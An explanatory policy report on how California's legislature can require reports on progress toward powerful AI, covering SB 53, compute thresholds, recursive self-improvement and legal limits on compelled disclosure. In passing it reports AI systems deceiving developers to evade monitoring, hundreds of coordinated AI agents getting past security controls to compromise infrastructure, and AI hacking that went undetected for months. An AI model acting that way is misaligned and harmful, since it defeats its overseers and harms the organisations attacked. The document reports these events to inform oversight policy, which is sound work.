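# How a State Legislature Can Require Reports on Progress Toward Powerful AI, and Why Milestones Are Hard to Define

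## What a report on AI progress is, and the terms it uses

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology (CDT) must tell the state legislature whether the legal definition of a "frontier model" still fits the technology. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have duties under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the law on advanced AI that California enacted in 2025, so an outdated definition changes who has to obey the law. CDT's page about the assignment reproduces the statutory instruction to assess "recent evidence and developments" and to recommend any changes to this definition and to two others that determine which companies are covered. The entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and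 Professions Code*, gives no end date.

A progress report is a required account of how capable AI systems are becoming and how fast. CDT's report is a narrow example because the statute requires only recommendations on the definitions. The department can hardly judge whether 10^26 operations still marks the frontier without some view of how quickly the frontier is moving, but it doesn't have to report that view. A legislature that wants more can order an agency to track AI progress directly, or order developers to report what they see inside their own companies.

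### Accidents, safety practices and progress

A law that requires "reports on AI" can mean different kinds of documents. One is an incident report, in which a developer tells an authority that something went wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls such an event a "critical safety incident". One occurs, for example, when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. Another occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

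Incident reports arrive after the event, and only if the event meets the definition. No report is due when a model becomes much more capable without hurting anyone, and even serious events may fall outside the definition. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who is sponsoring a bill to strengthen SB 53, writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the reporting threshold, including an attack that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that attack, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) coordinated, got past security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure, according to a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bauer-Kahan notes that much of what the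 public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

A report on safety practices describes what a developer does to keep risk down. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute limits "catastrophic risk" to harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A legislator can learn from a framework how a company decides that a model is dangerous, but perhaps not how much better this year's model is than last year's. These documents do contain some information about progress, since the framework must cover the company's capability thresholds and the company must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. Someone could compare several years of them to get a rough history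 of progress. But each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so the results may not be comparable between companies, or even between years at the same company.

A progress report describes how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, whether or not anything has gone wrong and however careful the developer is. California's legislature evidently wanted something like this. The findings at the start of SB 53 cite a need for legislation "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. But the duties that follow mostly concern incidents and safety practices. SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would come closer. It would require the largest developers to disclose each month, in a public "frontier visibility report", how they divide their computing resources among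 research and development, risk mitigation and service to customers. Those figures would describe the effort that goes into building more capable systems, but the capability of the resulting systems would have to be measured separately.

### Who reports to whom

Information about AI progress starts inside the companies that build the models, and a legislature sees only what gets out. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish some of it. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. "Large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish the framework. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe and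 justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers send other reports confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). These include incident reports and periodic summaries of any assessment that a large frontier developer makes of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. SB 53 exempts both from the California Public Records Act. The summaries are a small part of the statute, but they matter more for tracking progress than that suggests. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a new model in its own research for months while the state's only regular source of information about it was a confidential summary.

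CDT will send the legislature its recommendations on the definitions, and OES will give it anonymized annual summaries of incidents starting in 2027, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. CDT invited comments through a public web form and asked respondents to leave out confidential or proprietary information. Developers' confidential summaries go to OES, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. So the agency responsible for judging where the frontier lies does not receive the developers' private reports.

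Most of this information comes from the developer. An outside evaluator who reports to an agency would provide a separate account. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. SB 813, a 2026 law, lets California certify private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess AI systems for risk. That system is not operating yet, and the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to post the criteria for applicants. Employees can also provide information, and SB 53 protects those who report certain safety concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities.

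### How developers train a model, and what "compute" counts

SB 53 regulates frontier models, which it treats as a subset of foundation models. A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind general-purpose chatbots. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output.

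Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The developer's software feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the token that follows, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

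Developers then improve the result. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or specialist documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, and a scoring procedure grades the attempt, based for instance on whether a program ran or which reply a human rater preferred. The software then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can repeat these later stages many times on the same underlying model, so its capability may rise considerably without a new training run that a law could treat as creating a new model. SB 53 addresses this by adding the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to those of the original training run.

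That running total is the model's training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the first stage of training there is a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The six counts roughly two operations per weight to produce each prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one trillion weights, all active on every token, would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do this. A hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice, because chips are idle for part of the time while data reaches them.

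Drafters like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it measures only what goes into a model, and the same amount of compute produces more capability each year. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that the reason for CDT's annual review is that efficiency gains could let training runs below 10^26 FLOP produce more capable and riskier models.

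Researchers mostly measure AI capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks used to score models, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. Any such measure becomes an indicator when someone reports it repeatedly to show the state or pace of progress. A milestone is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, that developers or officials must report or act on once the indicator crosses it. If a law required developers to publish their models' time horizon every quarter, the time horizon would be the indicator, and "one month of skilled work" could be a milestone.

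### AI that does AI research

In the year between SB 53's passage and late 2026, AI systems made what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls "striking advances" in fields from mathematics to coding. By then, models had also found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into external databases.

AI systems that are good at coding and mathematics can do some of the work of AI researchers, much of which is writing code and analysing experiments. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. It ranges from drafting code for an engineer to proposing an experiment, running it and interpreting the outcome. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input.

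Official and scholarly definitions of recursive self-improvement differ somewhat. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a model that can design its own successor "without human input". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues apply the term to the full automation of AI research and development, which they say could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each new system speeds up the development of the next. Read strictly, the governor's wording would exclude a company where one engineer still approves each design, even if AI did everything else. Both definitions describe an end point, so a legislature that wants warning before then needs to know how much of the research AI already does and how much that speeds up the work.

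Nobody knows how long that stretch is. Newsweek quotes a post by Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, saying that full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027, though he stressed "great uncertainty". His forecast deserves some discount because his group sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27. If he is right, CDT's second annual report, due on 1 January 2028, would come after full recursive self-improvement had begun.

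### State legislation from 2024 to December 2026

California's interest in measuring AI progress dates to September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown and undergo annual outside audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called instead for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group of experts, whose task included such an analysis of frontier models, according to a California Senate press release. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind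 them, and gives public bodies the power to check.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Earlier proposals gave state officials more power to change the definition of a frontier model. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update its definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Early drafts of SB 53 gave similar authority to the Attorney General, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the final text, the California Department of Technology (CDT) can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass, so CDT's assignment takes the form of a report.

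New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when Newsom signed SB 53. By October 2026, both New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws, as John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute writes in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but does not list progress reports by name.

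The incidents of 2026 then led California to go further. Newsom signed SB 813 in September, and on the 18th he ordered recommendations for stronger AI safety law. The recommendations, which his administration published on 18 November, include mandatory independent oversight, transparency into automated AI research, and state authority to cap recursive self-improvement.

On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. SB 27 would use the same threshold, add the monthly reports, and let OES limit the computing resources that developers devote to frontier research. Neither bill is law. The new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*),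 three days after CDT's first report is due.

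## Whether a state should require such reports, and what it may lawfully compel

The companies that train frontier models know far more about them than any government does. A developer can watch a model's scores rise during training and measure how much faster its engineers work with the model's help. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that these companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise. A legislature without access to this information and expertise has to rely on product launches, interviews and leaks.

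### Why legislators might want the reports

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the legislature faces an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a rule written early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ordinary studies don't resolve the dilemma, because the technology has changed by the time they are published.

A reporting duty makes it less dangerous for legislators to delay restrictions, because they can watch whether the case for restrictions is growing. Early mistakes also do less harm, since a useless indicator would waste some of developers' staff time, whereas a badly drawn limit on training could hold back useful products for years. But someone still has to decide early what the reports should contain. California's legislature set the 10^26 threshold in 2025, and CDT is already reviewing it. The evidence also has to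 arrive before the decision it is meant to inform, which leaves little time if Woodside's guess about 2027 is close to right.

Some of the people making this argument have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who belonged to the Carnegie report's writing group and has since joined Anthropic, also co-led the governor's working group that originally proposed "trust but verify". But John Bailey of AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

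Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued for the bill on grounds of competition. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to testing their models and adopting safety protocols. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill would write those commitments into law and create a level playing field. The same reasoning applies to progress reports. A company that publishes an alarming result voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet, and requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage.

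Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills came out of committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Akul Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A week later, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (2026). Congress has also declined to stop the states from acting. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

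California is well placed to ask for such reports because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, so its officials can question executives and hear from employees more easily than officials in most other states. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also expect California's experience to inform federal policy, and there is already some evidence that it does. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, closely tracks the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have a federal official recommend updates to key definitions every year from 2028, much the same job SB 53 gave to CDT.

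### Why they might leave it alone

Many opponents of state reporting rules object less to the reports than to having many states require them. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supports uniform federal standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The existing laws do differ. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Those two states also require large developers to keep current filings on their ownership, and Illinois requires outside audits.

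Progress reports could make this problem worse. A company can describe the same incident to three states, but if those states define "research compute" differently, it must keep three sets of accounts, and the public gets three series of figures that don't agree. The best reply is that only three states are involved, and they borrowed most of their definitions from one another. SB 53 also allows OES to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. A state that legislates later could avoid most of the duplication by asking developers for copies of what they already send to California.

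The federal government's usual complaint is that state laws burden companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes Washington's opposition to state frontier laws to a fear that overregulation will discourage AI development. The complaint seems weak when applied to reports alone. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on large companies, which surely track their computing because it is among their largest costs. The burden grows if reports are monthly, if each needs legal review, or if an honest error brings a large penalty.

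A shortage of technical staff is a better objection. A monthly figure from a developer is of little use if nobody at the agency can tell when it is implausible. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess. The state can hire (one member of their writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined OES), and under SB 813 it can draw on private verifiers. But it would compete for those people with the companies it wants to check.

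Some critics who want stricter law fear that a legislature that receives a thick annual report may feel it has dealt with the problem, and that disclosure may displace stronger duties. Colorado offers a partial example from another field of AI regulation. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Defenders of reporting answer that it is a first step. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the final step, and Becker's SB 27 combines monthly reports with a power to limit research computing.

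The remaining objection is that requiring these reports is a job for the federal government. In a March 2026 framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security implications, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a milder version of this argument when they released the Great American AI Act. AI risks "don't stop at state lines", they wrote in an article that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes, and people in every state use systems built in one. The federal government also has better access to some evidence. Under a June 2026 executive order, certain developers can voluntarily share models with it before release so that it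 can assess security risks.

This is a good argument for a federal reporting duty, but it does not show that states should wait for one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, fears a federal law would turn the states' minimum into a national maximum. California has the companies and has already begun, so the case for collecting a small set of well-defined figures there looks stronger than the case against. In a state with no major developer and no technical staff, a separate reporting requirement would probably add more paperwork than knowledge.

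### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies too. How much it limits a reporting law depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive. Courts generally apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to commercial speech such as advertising. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that test, a state that compels purely factual and uncontroversial commercial speech needs to show little more than a reasonable purpose.

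The most important case for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned AB 587, a 2022 state law on social media. It required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year. Each company had to state whether and how it defined certain categories of content, including hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to describe its policies on each category and count the posts it had flagged and acted on. A company that left out or misstated required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

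X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in 2023. The trial court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. A panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith explained that the reports were not commercial speech, because they did not propose a transaction, were not advertisements, and gave a company no economic motive for what it put in them. They required each company to describe its practices in the state's terms, and so to reveal its opinion on bitterly contested questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. California replied that the law was only a transparency measure, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" A law that compels non-commercial speech on a subject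 the state chooses must pass strict scrutiny even if it aims at transparency. This law probably could not, because narrower demands would still have informed the public. California could have asked whether a company moderated a category of content without making the company define it. The state did not argue that the law would survive strict scrutiny.

The panel blocked the demands for definitions, for policies on each category and for statistics by category. It did not decide whether a state may require companies to file their terms of service and describe generally how they enforce them. It also distinguished California's law from a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" from platforms but did not mention controversial topics. The ruling was preliminary, and the panel found only that X was likely to win. California settled in February 2025 and gave up enforcing the blocked provisions.

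AB 587 required companies to report ordinary counts of posts. The court ruled against this requirement because the law sorted the posts into contested categories, so a company had to take a position on each category before it could count anything. An AI reporting law could fail for the same reason if its figures depend on a disputed concept. The table applies the court's reasoning to several kinds of AI report, but its ratings are inferences because no court considered these reports.

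| What the developer must report | What it has to express | Exposure under *X Corp.* |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for each model | An amount, counted by a fixed method | Low |
| Scores on a benchmark that the state names | A test result, though the developer may dispute what it means | Fairly low |
| Compute divided between research and risk mitigation | An amount, plus a judgment about what counts as mitigation | Moderate |
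| The text of an existing safety policy | Views the developer has already put in its own words | Uncertain; the court left a similar question open |
| How close the developer is to recursive self-improvement, or how likely a catastrophe is | An opinion on a disputed question, in the state's terms | High |

The monthly reports in SB 27 fall in the middle row. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so a company could object that the state is forcing it to declare which of its work is "risk mitigation". That objection would be weaker if the definition relied on observable facts, such as which team ran the job or what purpose the project's records give. AB 1 is more open to legal challenge where it would make developers assess recursive self-improvement as a threat, at least if they must report their conclusions.

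The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in August 2024 in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. According to a commentary from AEI, it blocked a California requirement that online services write assessments of the risk that children would see harmful material. It did so even though the assessments went to the state in confidence, so a developer's private filing with OES is not automatically safe from a First Amendment challenge. Two California climate laws suggest that courts might treat opinions and figures differently. In November 2025 a Ninth Circuit panel temporarily blocked SB 261, which requires companies to report on their climate-related financial risks, but not SB 253, which requires them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The panel gave no reasons, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat AI.

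California would have good arguments in an AI case. AB 587 and the children's law both concerned what people may say and read online, which the First Amendment protects directly. A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is closer to a product safety test. Courts may also be more willing than the *X Corp.* panel to treat company reports as commercial speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) that the Supreme Court seems to be moving towards treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial, and that the panel took a different approach. But the danger from advanced AI has become a political controversy, and the more people argue about recursive self-improvement, the easier it is for a developer to call a forced statement about it an opinion.

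A drafter can lower the risk by asking for raw figures and existing documents, and leaving the interpretation to an agency or an outside evaluator. If a court applied strict scrutiny, legislative findings that explain why a less demanding report would not be enough would help. A severability clause would also help, because California courts normally keep the valid parts of a law that has one. A duty to report compute could then survive even if a court struck down a duty to forecast risk.

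### Federal override

Under the doctrine of preemption, a state law must give way to a valid federal law that displaces or conflicts with it. No federal statute yet preempts state frontier AI laws, but the executive branch has tried to discourage them by other means.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. As Broadband Breakfast reports, it directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The order does not cancel any state law, and EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no power to do so. A state therefore risks a lawsuit and the loss of some grant money, but its law stays in force unless a court blocks it.

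The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried another route in July 2026. It sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had already repealed the act, as Robbie Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both sued over the act, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled, so those disputes set no precedent on what the executive branch can do. The FTC's theory also seems a poor fit for progress reports, because the Colorado act tried to prevent discriminatory decisions by AI, whereas a duty to report compute would not change a model's output.

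Federal legislation is a more serious threat. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026, but nobody has formally introduced it. The draft would bar states for three years from enacting or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. States could still enforce laws of general application and regulate how people use AI after its release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to most affect SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It would probably also preempt a required report on research computing, because such a report concerns only development. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

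Its sponsors moved to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state might still be able to require developers to publish benchmark scores, if these count as information about capability in general and so fall outside the barred areas. A duty to report the share of compute spent on reducing risk would be harder to defend.

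In return, the July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and redacted audits. They could also enforce the federal duties themselves. A legislature could then learn a good deal without its own reporting law, although the reports would go to the attorney general and contain only what federal law required.

Trahan has since changed direction, publishing a revised outline on 19 November that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two other proposals that would not override stronger state laws, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Even under a floor, as Broadband Breakfast points out, someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective".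 That is hard to decide for a progress report, because a monthly account of computing resources gives a legislature different information from a federal safety report but does not obviously protect anyone more.

The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 with a Democratic majority in the House, and bills not passed by then lapse. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state AI laws will take agreement between the parties. A broad federal override therefore looks less likely than it did in June, but someone drafting a California bill cannot rule it out. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act as written could conflict with some of the testing and control requirements in California's new bills.

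A legislature can protect part of its work from legal challenge by assigning it to its own agency. Ordering CDT to study AI progress places no duty on developers, so it raises no compelled-speech problem, and none of these federal proposals appears to cover it. However, the agency would have to rely on public and volunteered information unless another law required developers to supply more.

### Conduct outside the state

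Developers train models in data centres across the country and abroad, so a California law would often require reports on work done outside the state. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade too heavily. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. X Corp. raised it in its challenge to AB 587 but did not rely on it in its request for a preliminary injunction, so the Ninth Circuit did not rule on the issue.

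The Supreme Court's main recent decision on the point, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), is fairly favorable to states. California had banned the sale of pork from very tightly confined pigs, and almost all the farms affected were in other states. The Court upheld the ban. It rejected the argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct in other states. Challengers can still argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but the justices disagreed about how courts should make that comparison.

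A reporting duty fits fairly comfortably within these limits if it applies equally to in-state and out-of-state companies and depends on a real connection with the state, such as an office or customers who use the model there. The connection is weakest for a developer based elsewhere that uses a new model only inside its own company. A power to restrict computing, like the one in SB 27, is more open to legal challenge than a power to require reports about it. If OES told a company to slow its research in a Texas data centre, California would be controlling work in another state rather than only requiring information about it.

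### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. How a developer divides its computing between research and other uses could well qualify. If the share that goes to research rose suddenly, rivals might infer that a large training run had begun.

Trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a state that makes a company hand them over and then publishes them may owe compensation. The Supreme Court established this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers gave to federal regulators. The Court found that a company had no claim if it submitted data knowing that the government might disclose it, but could have one if the government had promised secrecy. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled on this ground against a Massachusetts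 law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them.

AI companies have begun to make these arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company claimed that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech.

SB 53 avoids much of the problem by allowing redactions and keeping some filings confidential, and the FRONTIER Act would permit similar redactions. But the public would learn nothing about progress from a report with its main figures blacked out. A state could require developers to give an agency exact compute figures in confidence, and the agency could publish only ranges or totals across several companies. It could also publish each company's figures after a delay of some months, but AI is moving so fast that the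 legislature would lose much of the warning it wanted.

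## Ordering a state agency to report to the legislature

Ordering an agency to report is legally safer than ordering developers to report, but the agency may learn little that isn't already public. How much the legislature will learn from California's order to CDT depends largely on the order's wording, which takes up about a page of the state's code.

### CDT's instructions

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires CDT's annual assessment to cover recent evidence and developments relevant to the chapter that contains SB 53's duties for frontier developers. The assessment can therefore include new models, incidents and research on risk, but CDT has to send the legislature only its recommendations on three definitions.

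The section sets a target for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. "Frontier developer" should apply to companies that develop such models and "are themselves at the frontier", a phrase that seems meant to exclude latecomers. Under the current wording, a company that crosses 10^26 operations permanently becomes a frontier developer, even if it does so years after its rivals. CDT could recommend changing the definition so that it no longer covers such a company. "Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers, which SB 53 currently identifies by their revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates.

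A fixed threshold can cover too few models or too many. The Carnegie Endowment worried that efficient training would let risky models fall below it. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, raises the possibility that more models will exceed the threshold as computing improves and investment grows, so that a law written for a few well-funded companies comes to cover many.

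CDT must weigh five considerations before it recommends anything, including similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, CDT must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow, but it may consider a foreign threshold and reject it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law, so the instruction to align has little effect yet. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it could largely determine CDT's recommendation.

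CDT must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community (developers who publish models for others to use and modify) and government bodies. The list does not name safety groups or the general public, but it is not exclusive.

The other three considerations concern whether the definitions are workable. CDT must consider how well a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover it. CDT should aim for definitions that let developers find this out earlier, that make coverage simpler to determine, and that someone other than the developer can verify.

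A threshold based on training compute gives earlier notice than one based on test scores, because a developer can't know a model's scores until the model exists. It is also simpler, since people can disagree about which test to use and how much help to give the model. But test scores are easier for outsiders to verify, because anyone with access to a released model can test it, while outsiders can usually only estimate the compute used to train it. A revenue threshold does fairly well on all three criteria, at least for a listed company that publishes its accounts.

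These considerations matter because CDT doesn't have to propose a new number. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that CDT may instead recommend criteria based on what models can do. The governor's working group had advised policymakers to make sure they could replace a metric as well as update its value. CDT may follow that advice, but a capability test would have to be very good to make up for being late and complicated.

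CDT must submit its report under section 9795 of the Government Code, which sets the general rules for how agencies file reports with the legislature. Section 22757.14 does not require the legislature to hold a hearing, vote or reply, and it does not require CDT to publish a draft.

### How CDT gathered evidence

The California Department of Technology (CDT) collected comments through a form on its website. It said that anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organization, and that it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. The form had a part for each definition and another for optional input. CDT also offered information sessions on how to submit input, not on the state of AI. It reserved the right to publish every response with the submitter's name.

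A form like this mostly collects arguments. A developer could tell CDT that 10^26 is too low but could not support the claim with confidential figures, because CDT asked respondents to leave those out. The deadline also fell seven months before the report was due, so commenters could not address anything that became public later. By September, for example, the Governor of California was citing hacking by AI agents that had in some instances gone undetected for months. CDT can still consider such events, since the statute refers to recent evidence, but it would do so without public comment on them.

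In August 2026, California's register of agency reports listed due dates for CDT's report as far ahead as 2039, but it showed no report as filed.

CDT ordinarily approves and oversees the state's information technology projects, which is very different work from judging frontier AI. The legislature did not expect to spend much on the added expertise. The floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), estimates that CDT's assessments and report could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, depending on staffing. Under an earlier version of the bill, the California Department of Justice expected to pay about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). At that rate of $250,000 a post, CDT's money would pay for between one and four people.

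### Why CDT recommends rather than decides

In July 2025 the bill gave this job to the Attorney General, who could have changed the law's coverage directly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, a "large developer" would be anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General would define the term by regulation, but the original definition would continue until a regulation existed. The committee listed the same five considerations, but without the instruction to align with federal definitions.

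The draft also barred the Attorney General from using the rulemaking power to reach less well-resourced developers or developers significantly behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal for managing it. Section 22757.14 contains no such duty. The legislature gave up this early warning along with the rulemaking power, even though the warning would have imposed nothing on developers.

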